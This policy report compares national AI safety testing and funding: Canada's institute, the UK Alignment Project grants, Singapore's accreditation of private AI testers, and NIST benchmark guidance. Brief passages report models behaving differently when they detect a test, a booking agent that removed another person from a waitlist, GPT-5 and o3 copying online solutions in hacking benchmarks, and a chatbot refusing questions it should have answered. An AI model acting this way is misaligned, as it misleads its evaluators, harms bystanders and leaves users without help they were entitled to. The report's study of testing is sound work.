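Cohere, a Toronto company that sells mainly to businesses, is Canada's one prominent language-model developer. In June 2025 it said it would collaborate on research with the institute (BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*). A second agreement, a non-binding memorandum, followed on 19 August (BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses*). Officials cited it in the minister's briefing note on the institute as an example of cooperation on "AI safety research and testing", but the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) presents it as a way to bring Cohere's technology into the public service and help Canada export AI.

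The June partnership is therefore the more likely basis for any safety testing, but neither side seems to have published results from it. The arrangement is also awkward for the government, which is promoting Cohere and considering its products for the public service while one of its own bodies is supposed to study their safety. A critical report on Cohere would be good evidence of the institute's independence.

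Canada looks to Britain for knowledge of the strongest models. On 13 October 2026, the day after a British minister confirmed that the UK institute was again evaluating the latest models, the two countries renewed their partnership on AI security. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) describes the partnership as combining Canada's strength in research with British expertise in testing. The two governments will work on compatible standards and regularly exchange information on what frontier models can do. They will share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the US, Australia and New Zealand.

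The promises about staff and testing are weaker, with the governments only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. In 2024 they had said they would put measures in place for secondments and share their computing resources, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*. They are still exploring exchanges two years later, which suggests that few people have moved between the institutes. Exchanges would benefit Canada because its staff could learn to build and run evaluations by working beside people who have done it for three years.

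### Adding in-house testing or buying it

So far Canada seems to be adding some testing inside government and relying on its allies for the rest, with no clear sign that it is buying evaluations from private firms. The June strategy assigns testing to the institute, and the NRC is the obvious place to do it, since its scientists already develop benchmarks and have contributed to joint tests with other countries. The NRC is also getting federal money to expand its computing facility, and will help lead a separate C$95 million secure facility. Public employees would run the evaluations there, though they would work for a different agency from the office that sets the priorities.

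The new money does not bring access to unreleased models. The agreement with Cohere covers no other developer. The British partnership gives Canada some of what the UK institute knows, but the institute learns less whenever American companies withhold a model from it. Canada could still start with open-weight models, and the US centre's reports on DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 show what a small team can do with them.

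## The Alignment Project: research grants from a testing institute

Canada also funds safety research through the Alignment Project, an international fund that Britain's AISI created and leads. CIFAR committed C$1 million to it in February 2026. AI alignment aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, without harmful side effects and under human control. CIFAR has academics judge its own grants, whereas AISI's scientists write the fund's research questions, screen the applications, help the best applicants improve theirs and stay in touch with the winners.

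### From £15 million to £27 million

AISI launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. Its public backers include UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, and Australia's AI safety institute, which joined in February 2026. Its private backers include the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. At the launch, the UK government said that backers could give research grants, provide computing power or invest in start-ups.

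Most awards are between £50,000 and £1 million. Researchers can also request computing resources, and DIGIT reported that up to £5 million in cloud credits was initially available. This support allows experiments that would have exceeded the cap on computing costs in CIFAR's second Catalyst round.

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, thought about 100 were very promising, but the fund could not afford them all. He appealed publicly for donors and put the gap at £13–17 million. By February 2026 AISI had raised another £12 million, nearly half of it from OpenAI, and announced 60 awards. About one in 13 applications succeeded, and the average award was roughly £450,000.

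Canada's contribution, about 2% of the total, pays for four Canadian projects at up to C$165,000 a year each. At that maximum rate, the money would last about 18 months. Amii (2026) reports that its researchers lead two of the projects. Canada is therefore still paying its own researchers, though they now belong to a larger international group.

In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government promised a second round for summer 2026. That round did not happen, and by August AISI had announced on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. AISI gave no reason on the site. The first round had used the whole £27 million, so a second would have needed new money.

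### How AISI's scientists shape the research

The fund's agenda starts from two questions: how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that do not try to. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) divided these into narrower questions for particular disciplines, so that an economist or a mathematician with no background in AI safety could start working on them. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* explains that the staff deliberately chose areas they thought other safety researchers underrated.

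They also admit that some topics got more detail because AISI's own teams had worked on them. The main example is debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a less capable judge decides which is right. Irving had helped develop the theory. Working scientists can set much more precise questions than a ministry could, but they tend to favour their own subjects. AISI reduced this bias by accepting good proposals on topics outside its list.

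Applicants first described their problem in no more than 500 words. Scientists at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called research sponsors, judged these outlines. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists the criteria as relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. The timetable allowed only a week for this, from 10 to 17 September 2025, though AISI may have needed longer given how many people applied.

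Each shortlisted team then had about four weeks to work with a sponsor on its methods, risks and budget. A separate panel assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions. AISI kept the sponsors off the panel so that they could not argue for proposals they had helped to write, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

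After the award, grantees typically have a monthly call with their sponsor, and AISI pays them monthly in arrears once they have reported on agreed milestones. CIFAR's Catalyst grantees report only after a year and at the end of the grant. AISI can therefore notice a failing project much sooner, but this takes up a considerable amount of its scientists' time.

In-house expertise did not make the fund faster. AISI planned to notify the winners in November 2025 but announced them in February 2026, nearly seven months after applications opened. CIFAR's second Catalyst round took nearly six months. The search for more money may explain some of AISI's delay.

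### Test awareness, Scientist AI and the economics of forgetting

One of the funded projects could directly improve AISI's testing. Three research leaders at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, are studying "test awareness", a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it. The grant supports five full-time researchers for two years, according to the ELLIS Institute (2026). AISI has seen a few models behave differently after noticing a test, and if this becomes common, it cannot fully trust its test scores. CIFAR could fund the same research, but AISI's staff could also try the findings on a model before its release.

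LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system it calls Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The researchers train the checker to pursue goals of its own as little as possible, which should reduce the risk of deception. Another part tracks the source and trustworthiness of information from the web.

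Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board. AISI's rules require it to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of assessment, but it did not explain in its announcement how it handled this one.

Other projects are further from AISI's daily work. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could steer AI systems, for example by making the systems remember some things and forget others. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which could make a model's behaviour easier to predict. Few established professors would leave their posts to join the British civil service, but a grant can pay for some of their time and for younger researchers to work with them.

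The first grants are less than a year old, and AISI's descriptions of them cover plans rather than results. The ELLIS grant should run until about early 2028. Many of the 60 projects will probably fail, but that would not make the fund a mistake. Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that no single approach to alignment is very likely to work, which is a good reason to pay for many different ones.

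The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also run two schemes with smaller awards. Its *Grants* describes both, and its *Strengthening AI resilience* gives the size of the systemic safety awards.

| Scheme | Sum for each project | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants, announced in May 2024 | Up to £200,000 (20 projects) | Protect infrastructure and institutions, such as hospitals and financial markets, from failures and misuse of AI |
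| Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 | £50,000 to £200,000 | Solve open problems in AI security, including cyberattacks and attempts to get around safeguards |
| Alignment Project, opened in July 2025 | £50,000 to £1 million | Keep advanced AI systems under human control |

### Donations from companies that AISI tests

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund. AISI tests models from OpenAI and from Anthropic, another backer. The government did not publish separate figures for Anthropic, Microsoft or Amazon Web Services, so the companies' combined share is unknown.

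AISI might go easy on its donors. The money pays outside researchers, so AISI would not have to lay off its testers if a company stopped giving. But the government calls the fund AISI's flagship project, and losing a fifth of it after a critical test report would be embarrassing.

AISI's published guidance for the fund has no rule about donors whose models AISI tests. Its provisions on conflicts of interest concern the fair assessment of applications. General government rules on conflicts presumably apply too, but the guidance does not explain how. It also allows each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria, which could give a company some influence over who gets money.

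OpenAI's account is more reassuring. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company writes that its money does not influence selection and only increases the number of already vetted projects the fund can support. Nothing public contradicts this, but it is a donor's assurance about its own conduct, and AISI's rules would have allowed OpenAI to do more.

The rules on publication are also weak. AISI told applicants that it would decide on restrictions case by case, depending on the project and its funding source, and advised them to ask before publishing. A grantee who found a serious fault in a donor's model would need a firmer guarantee of being allowed to publish it.

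Two of the advisers who help guide the fund's direction also have links to companies. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board. He was already an adviser in July 2025, months before OpenAI announced its donation. Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind.

There is no sign so far that the donations have made AISI's tests more lenient. AISI published its critical finding about GPT-6 Astra seven months after OpenAI's donation. The more realistic danger is that a company could influence the choice of research to favour projects that help its products, which outsiders would find very hard to detect. AISI could remove much of the doubt by publishing how much each company gave and which applications each company scored.

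### Grants and scientists' time

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who want AISI to support private testing firms, advise it against "becoming a research funder". They argue that AISI's technical staff are its most critical asset and should concentrate on work where it can add something unique. They gave this advice in November 2026, more than a year after AISI began awarding grants.

Suppose an AISI scientist spent 15 minutes on each of the 800 outlines in the first round and five hours with each of the 101 shortlisted teams. That would come to about 700 hours, or more than four months of one person's work. A monthly hour-long call with each of the 60 grantees would take more than a third of a full-time job until the projects end. An institute with more than 100 technical staff can spare the time, but probably only a few of them can judge a mathematical proposal about debate.

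Some of those few have since left. Irving and two others from the alignment team, which had run the fund, helped found a non-profit called Resolution, and more of the team's researchers are joining them. Irving gave family reasons and planned to remain an adviser to AISI, so there is no evidence that the grant work drove him away. The departures do show a weakness of a fund that relies on in-house experts, because AISI has to compete with well-funded employers to replace them, while CIFAR can replace one academic reviewer with another.

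Resolution, now one of those employers, has received $160 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). That is more than four times the Alignment Project's total funding, so British public money matters less to the field than it did in 2025.

Irving makes the best case for the fund. When he left Google DeepMind for AISI, he believed most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies, which have the models and the computing power. He now calls that "a bad take". He thinks the companies' safety teams pursue a narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that independent researchers might find strategies that succeed. OpenAI also argues that outside teams should test ideas that do not fit any one company's plans.

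As in Canada, grants also protect part of the research from interruptions like the one in September. Projects that use computing or model credits from American companies are less protected.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI develop large research programmes with ARIA, helping to set priorities and lending its technical teams. ARIA could take over the contracts and payments, which would reduce AISI's administrative work. But AISI would still set priorities and advise researchers, which are the tasks that take up scientists' time.

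AISI has the most reason to keep funding projects like the one on test awareness, because its own testers need the results and can help produce them. ARIA or a private funder could run the grants in economics and pure mathematics, perhaps with an AISI scientist on the panel.

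## Singapore: building a market of private AI testers

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Britain to have a list of accredited private firms that test AI for public buyers. Singapore opened such a list on 14 October 2026 with five firms, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which develops and regulates the country's digital and media industries, runs the work through a non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. The two bodies write methods, give away software and introduce companies that use AI to companies that can test it, but they don't carry out the tests themselves.

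### From free software to accredited testers

IMDA started in 2022 by releasing AI Verify, a testing framework that lets a company check its own AI system against 11 principles of AI governance. It set up the foundation the next year to develop AI Verify further. According to TechNode Global, seven members guide the foundation's strategy: IMDA, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI company owned by the state investor Temasek.

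The first version of AI Verify covered traditional AI but not systems that write free text. The foundation therefore added Project Moonshot, a free toolkit for evaluating large language models and applications companies build on them. But a hospital cannot rely on software to determine which risks matter most or what score is good enough.

To learn from practitioners, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched a pilot in February 2025 that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of these organisations were in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including the UK, the US and Germany. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how the pairs chose risks, built tests and judged the answers.

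IMDA used those lessons to write its Starter Kit, a set of voluntary test methods. The May 2025 draft covered four risks: made-up facts, undesirable content, leaks of private data, and prompts that trick the application into misbehaving. After a public consultation, IMDA released the final *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* in January 2026. It covers five risks and includes guidance on how much testing an application needs and what scores are good enough. The foundation has since built the kit into the free Moonshot software.

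The Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened on 7 July 2025, continued to pair users with testers. Each test lasts up to three months and ends with a published case study, according to the OECD's database entry *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The sandbox used the draft Starter Kit as its baseline and asked participants to explain which parts they had not found relevant. It admits only applications from which IMDA can learn something new, such as AI agents or uses in an industry that the pilot missed.

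The pilot also led to an accreditation scheme, which the digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced on 18 May 2026. Several participants had asked for accreditation, including Miguel Fernandes of the testing firm Resaro, who thought it would help ensure a common standard of assessment.

A month earlier, Singapore had proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI. *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), by IMDA and the government's business development agency, EnterpriseSG, names AI Verify, the Starter Kit and the sandbox as the standard's foundations. The standard should make test results easier to reproduce and compare. Pilot participants had wanted two testers to reach the same result on the same system, which may not happen without an agreed method. The text is still a proposal, and other countries'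 standards bodies will have to agree to it.

IMDA added a second Starter Kit, for AI agents, on the day the accreditation scheme opened. It has four steps: identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and activity logs, then keep monitoring and retesting. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an Australian case that shows why the logs matter. An agent that was supposed to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A tester who checked only whether the customer got a place might have passed the agent.

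### Applications instead of models

The sandbox tests applications that are in use or about to be, not the underlying models. An application combines a model with instructions, documents and other software. In one of the sandbox's 2026 projects, for example, the testing firm Guardrails AI examined a chatbot at Changi General Hospital that uses the hospital group's guidelines to answer junior doctors' questions about diagnosis, treatment and medication doses. Even if the model did very well on a public medical benchmark, the chatbot could still give the wrong dose because it retrieved the wrong page.

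The foundation gives two reasons for testing the whole application. First, how much error is tolerable depends on the use, since a made-up answer is a nuisance on a staff helpdesk but dangerous in a clinic. Second, every component a company adds to the model can fail. After examining a public health chatbot, the testing firm AIDX Tech concluded that fixed test sets cannot capture how such an application behaves in practice (AI Verify Foundation, 2025).

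An application can also fail by refusing too much. At Changi Airport, the pilot's testers measured how many of a visitor chatbot's refusals were to questions it should have answered. Such refusals matter a great deal to an airport, but a test for dangerous abilities would not detect them.

Like the private assurance proposed for Britain, the sandbox relies on ordinary commercial access, so the White House's September request would not have stopped any of its tests. American decisions can still affect Singapore, since any application built on one of the two Anthropic models under the June export restrictions would have needed a new model and new tests. The sandbox's tests also reveal little about frontier risks, which is the British proposal's main limitation too.

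### Colonoscopy reports at Changi General Hospital

One of the pilot's clearest case studies also comes from Changi General Hospital. Its staff had created an application that summarises doctors' colonoscopy reports and the laboratory findings on any tissue removed. It runs on a version of Anthropic's Claude and recommends follow-up care under an American clinical guideline. The AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) explains how SoftServe, a digital consulting company, tested the application.

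The hospital worried mainly that the summary might get a clinical fact wrong, such as the number of polyps, or recommend something that the guideline does not support. It also doubted the automated score it already used, which measured the general quality of a summary. Such a score can give every statement equal weight, although a wrong polyp count may make the whole summary useless.

SoftServe first compared eight facts that the application had extracted from each report with medical experts' answers, then separately compared the application's recommendation with the experts'. Its programmers also wrote the guideline as rules in computer code to check whether a recommendation followed from the facts. Other checks looked for contradictions, such as a summary that reported no adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) but gave a size for the largest one.

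**Metric and threshold.** SoftServe measured agreement with the experts on each fact and then on the recommendation. Most of the pilot's testers needed a second language model to judge the answers, but SoftServe could compare them with simple code. The foundation published no threshold for passing. It also didn't publish the scores, because the results belong to the hospital and SoftServe.

The two teams spent about 30 hours on the test and very little on running the model. Many of the pilot's other projects took 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks.

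The test was cheap partly because it was small. SoftServe used about 100 anonymised reports, and a simple formula gives the chance that a sample will reveal a fault:

**chance of seeing a fault at least once = 1 − (1 − fault rate)^number of tests**

A fault that affects one report in 100 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 reports, while one that affects one in 1,000 has only a 10% chance. SoftServe suggested that measuring accuracy in real use might take 1,000 examples, which would almost certainly reveal the more common fault and have a 63% chance of revealing the rarer one.

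SoftServe needed the experts both to define a good answer and to label reports, but they were busy. The coded guideline omitted some unusual cases, so the test had gaps. The team also ran out of time to check the experts' answers for contradictions. Such problems were common in the pilot, where 13 of the 17 projects had trouble finding or creating suitable test data.

The test still produced useful findings. The application sometimes made the right recommendation from a wrong fact, because different facts can lead to the same recommendation. A tester who checked only the recommendation would have missed the error, and the same error could have changed the recommendation for the next patient. Extracting the facts one at a time also seemed much more accurate than extracting them all at once, which gave the hospital an obvious improvement to try.

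### What accreditation covers

The first five firms in the AI Tester Accreditation Programme are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had tested applications in the 2025 pilot, though PwC's participant may not have been its Singapore firm. Asenion had shown interest in May but is not on the first list, and the foundation has not publicly explained why. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, has encouraged more experienced firms to apply.

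The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out five criteria:

| Criterion | What the foundation assesses |
|---|---|
| Technical competence | Whether the firm can carry out the particular tests it offers, judged against guidelines such as the Starter Kit |
| Good standing | The firm's track record and its commitment to doing business in Singapore |
| Finances | Whether the firm can stay in business |
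| Operations | Whether it has the staff and systems to take on work |
| Business scope | Whether its declared business matches what it can do |

Accreditation lasts 12 months, and firms must then reapply. The foundation can raise its requirements at each renewal, which is sensible because testing methods change quickly. It charges no fees, so small firms can afford to apply and the foundation does not earn more by accepting more firms.

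The foundation accredits firms for specific kinds of test, so a firm that is good at checking chatbots for made-up facts may not be accredited to test agents. The foundation makes clear that accreditation does not certify any AI system as safe. Even a good test covers only the agreed risks and the version the tester examined, and the buyer remains responsible for deciding whether to use the system.

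The limit on versions matters in practice because test results for one version may not hold for the next. Knovel Engineering tested a voice chatbot that plays a patient so that medical students at Nanyang Technological University can practise interviews. After the school made changes, the chatbot resisted manipulation better, but its handling of English and Chinese became unstable, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)*.

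### Why the market needed help

A buyer usually cannot tell a good AI test from a poor one. Singapore's Economic Development Board cites the foundation's view that companies struggle to find capable testers because nobody has clearly defined what makes a tester qualified (EDB, 2026). Teo put the buyer's question as "who can I trust as a tester?" (The Edge Singapore). A bank that cannot recognise careful work will tend to choose the cheapest offer. Careful firms then cannot charge enough to cover their extra costs, and some will cut corners or leave the market.

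An error in the pilot report shows how hard it is to judge a tester. In a guest article, a co-founder of Guardrails AI writes that a tester needs about 10,000 prompts to be 99.99% confident of catching a fault with a rate of 0.01%. By the formula above, 10,000 prompts would give only a 63% chance of seeing the fault at least once, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000. Few buyers would notice the mistake, but an accrediting body with statistical expertise could, and it would need to check each firm's methods only once for all buyers.

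Testing firms need a track record to win customers, but they can't build one until they have customers. The sandbox introduces them to companies with real applications and publishes a case study that they can show to future clients. Accredited firms may get further introductions. This costs the government little and is particularly useful for a start-up such as AIDX Tech, which is not well known.

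Matching companies with testers cannot create demand where companies see no reason to test. No general law in Singapore requires companies to have their AI applications tested, and the Starter Kits are voluntary. A company that pays for a test bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to its customers or patients. Costs also vary widely. The hospital's test took 30 hours, whereas Knovel spent 30 days on the medical school's voice chatbot because its staff tried many combinations by hand.

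Subsidies are meant to close some of this gap. IMDA and AI Verify Foundation said in *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) that they were working towards paying part of the tester's fee. The money would go to the company whose application is being tested, and one condition would be that the testing happens in Singapore. They do not appear to have published the amounts or the number of companies that have received subsidies.

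Regulation could eventually raise demand for testing more than subsidies do. In March 2026 Singapore updated its guidelines on AI in healthcare to clarify the duties of developers, hospitals and clinicians (Galvez, *Singapore updates guidelines on AI in healthcare to tighten governance*, 2026). Teo raised the possibility of AI safety regulation in September (AsiaOne, *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation*, 2026). By October the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026). If any of this leads to compulsory tests, Singapore will already have testing methods and some accredited firms.

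### The tested company pays

A tester whose income comes from the company it tests has a reason to be lenient, as financial auditors do. How serious this conflict is depends on who will read the report. A hospital that wants to find faults before its patients do gains nothing from a flattering result, but a company that sells hiring software may want a favorable report mainly to show its clients. This problem is not rare, since five of the pilot's 17 applications, including a tool for screening job candidates, were products that their makers meant to deploy at other businesses.

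IMDA's answer is partly to require that the tester be a separate organisation from the one that built or uses the application. Accreditation adds an incentive, because a firm known for weak tests might lose its place at the next renewal. At the foundation's event in May, Fion Lee-Madan of Asenion said accreditation would let testers prove their competence and independence.

This is a reasonable way to check competence, but it is weaker on independence. None of the five published criteria deals specifically with conflicts of interest. Testing firms may also advise clients on how to fix the faults they find, which is helpful but means that a firm judges its own advice when it tests again. The foundation could repeat a small sample of each firm's tests before renewing its accreditation. This would cost money, but it would show whether firms were missing faults they should have found.

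The foundation has an interest in the testing industry's growth, and it also decides which testing firms are good enough. Some of the companies that guide its strategy sell the models that applications run on. Because the tests cover applications, these companies have less at stake than they would if the foundation accredited testers of frontier models.

### Confidential results

IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the pilot's test results. In the sandbox, results also stay with the tester and the company, unless one of the two asks to share them and the others agree. Sector regulators may observe a project, but a participant can keep them out.

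Confidentiality probably made the programme possible. No law required companies to take part, so those that feared bad publicity could have stayed away. Some testers also worried about revealing their methods to competitors, especially for red teaming. The case studies still give other companies practical help. The sandbox now also asks participants to explain how they decided which results were good or bad, an explanation that would have been very useful in the hospital's study.

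But the government is paying to build a market of testers whose results it cannot see. It does not know how often hospital or bank applications fail, or whether accredited firms find more faults than unaccredited ones. If a tester reports no problems, the application may work well or the test may be poor. Publishing combined, anonymous results from all participants would protect the companies and still give the public some idea of how reliable these applications are.

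The published projects also do not show whether different testers would agree. Two testers worked on Changi Airport's chatbot in the pilot, but one attacked it with hostile prompts and the other simulated ordinary and unusual customers. To find out whether the methods are consistent, IMDA would have to give two firms the same application and task without letting either see the other's work. This would also be a good trial of the proposed ISO standard.

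### How much demand there is

By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). That total appears to combine the pilot's 17 applications with 13 from the sandbox. If so, the sandbox completed fewer tests in its first ten months than the pilot did in about three. The slower pace does not necessarily mean that interest fell, because the sandbox's requirement that each project produce new lessons may have kept some applicants out.

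Returning customers are better evidence. The AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* shows that Changi General Hospital, the technology company NCS and the chatbot maker Fourtitude took part in both 2025 and 2026, each time with a different testing firm. They presumably found the first test worthwhile. But they are only three of the original 17, and nobody has published what they paid. Some testers worked for free in the pilot or the sandbox, and a company that accepts a free test might not buy one at full price.

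Organisations outside the programme also show signs of commercial interest. In August 2026 CREST, a body that accredits cybersecurity firms, launched an accreditation for companies that test the security of generative AI. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reports that buyers cannot tell which providers have the right expertise, the same gap that Singapore identified. ST Engineering, a large Singaporean technology company, plans to open a centre in 2027 that will check the software in robots, drones and driverless taxis.

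Buyers do have trouble choosing testers, but there is less evidence so far that Singapore's approach will solve the problem. Some companies will test again when the government helps. It is unknown whether they will keep paying once that help ends. The number of paid tests outside the sandbox would be the best measure of success, and the foundation could collect it from accredited firms when they apply for renewal in October 2027.

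### The Singapore AI Safety Institute

Singapore's AI Safety Institute, at Nanyang Technological University, studies and tests AI models for safety risks, whereas the sandbox's private firms test finished applications. The institute also represents Singapore in joint tests with other national institutes. It does not run the accreditation programme, and its work is separate from that of the university's medical school, which took part in the sandbox as a customer.

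The two sides do exchange knowledge. For the Starter Kit on agents, IMDA drew on the institute's work, lessons from the sandbox, and advice from more than 20 companies and testing firms, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Agents are a natural subject for collaboration between the two, because a fault may come from the model's own behaviour or from the permissions and tools a company has given it.

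Singapore relies mainly on measures other than private application testers to counter cyberattacks by stronger models. In October IMDA set up a taskforce of more than 20 leaders and experts from telecommunications, media, cybersecurity and AI to improve defences in the sectors it oversees. The taskforce will share intelligence on new methods of attack and expects to publish practical guidelines in the first half of 2027.

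## NIST: measurement methods and voluntary standards

NIST began writing methods for testing machines in the late 1960s, starting with automated fingerprint systems, and has since run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems, according to its *SI measurement and evaluation*. In its long-running public evaluations, NIST tests only technology that its owners have submitted. Its AI guidance is also voluntary, so it has influence only when buyers, lawmakers, courts or other governments decide to use it.

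### From public draft to contract

NIST guidance usually starts with research or a workshop. In May 2026 more than 400 people from government, industry and universities met to discuss how to handle AI incidents, from cyberattacks on AI systems to harm from an AI's own unintended actions. NIST published their views in November, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of its guidelines on cybersecurity incidents among the next steps. Once staff have enough material, they write a public draft, take comments for about six weeks to three months, and revise the text. They may then offer it to an international committee as the basis for a standard.

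A buyer such as a bank can make NIST's guidance binding on a supplier by writing it into their contract. Federal purchasing could have a bigger effect. According to NIST, the US centre has agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to commercial models. If those evaluations follow NIST's methods, companies that want government customers will have a good reason to learn them.

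Legislators can also refer to NIST documents in laws. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to a company that finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework.

Ignoring NIST's guidance can become risky even when no law requires companies to follow it. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a note to clients, the law firm Crowell & Moring discusses a draft that was open for comment until January 2026. The firm expects that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs could come to treat the framework as the benchmark for whether a company took enough care. A company that suffered a breach might then have to explain in court why it had not followed the framework.

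### The AI Risk Management Framework

Congress called for NIST's best-known AI document, the *AI Risk Management Framework*, in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It asked for a voluntary resource for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI, according to NIST's road map for the framework. NIST staff gathered evidence through a public request for information, several drafts and a series of workshops. They published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, according to the framework itself.

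NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital that wanted to use a chatbot would start by deciding who is responsible for it (govern). It would work out who will use the chatbot and what could go wrong (map), test for those problems (measure), and then decide whether to fix, restrict or withdraw it (manage). NIST set no passing scores, so the framework can suit almost any organisation, but an organisation that follows it carelessly can still claim to use it.

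NIST adapts the framework to particular fields through "profiles". It published one on generative AI in July 2024, about 20 months after ChatGPT's release, and released a concept note for another on critical infrastructure in April 2026.

NIST is revising the framework, partly for political reasons, despite the years of public consultation behind it. According to a notice in the online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A company can keep using the 2023 version of the framework, but the Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the generative AI profile, so a similar revision of the profile would change what a company in Texas has to do to use the defence.

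### How the benchmark guidance changes a result

In January 2026 the US centre published a much more technical draft, AI 800-2, on testing language models with automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its main readers as technical staff at companies that develop, use or test AI. The draft divides evaluation into three stages: defining the objective and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

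Suppose a company announces that its Model A is the best programmer available because it solved 78% of the tasks on a coding benchmark, while a rival, Model B, solved 74%. The benchmark has 100 tasks, and each model tried each task once. A tester who followed the draft would find several things to correct.

| Stage | Problem with the announcement | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Define the objective and select benchmarks | Every task involves fixing a small bug in Python, which is only part of a programmer's job | Make a claim about fixing bugs, or add benchmarks that cover other work |
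| Run the evaluation | The company spent weeks improving its prompts for Model A and no time on Model B. Model A also found three of its fixes online | Give both models a fair chance to do their best, read the transcripts, and count the copied fixes as failures |
| Analyse and report | The company gives no margin of error and no details of its set-up | Publish the margins, prompts, settings and number of attempts, and claim no more than the results support |

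Without the copied fixes, Model A's score drops to 75%. A standard formula then gives the margin of error:

**95% margin ≈ 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of tasks)**

Model A's margin of error is about 8.5 percentage points in either direction. The one-point lead and the original four-point lead are both well within that margin, so neither shows which model is better. To reduce the margin to two points, the tester would need about 1,800 tasks. An honest announcement that buyers could rely on would say that both models fixed about three-quarters of 100 Python bugs and that the test did not show which was better.

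Copied answers are a problem in AI testing. NIST reported that the US centre's staff read transcripts of tests on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet. They found one such instance for o3, an older OpenAI model, and none for the other models.

The formula treats the 100 tasks as a sample of all similar tasks. In a companion report, AI 800-3, NIST separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider group of tasks the benchmark represents, according to ExecutiveGov. Running the same 100 tasks repeatedly shrinks the margin of error for accuracy on those tasks. But a buyer wants to know how the model would do on new tasks, which requires testing more tasks as well as doing more runs. NIST tested a more advanced statistical method on results from 22 models and three benchmarks, and found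 that in many cases it measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

In the most detailed public criticism of the draft, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University argue that accuracy alone reveals too little about AI agents. Two agents may both succeed 70% of the time, but one always fails on the same tasks while the other fails unpredictably. A company can work around only the first agent's failures, by not giving it those tasks. The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily.

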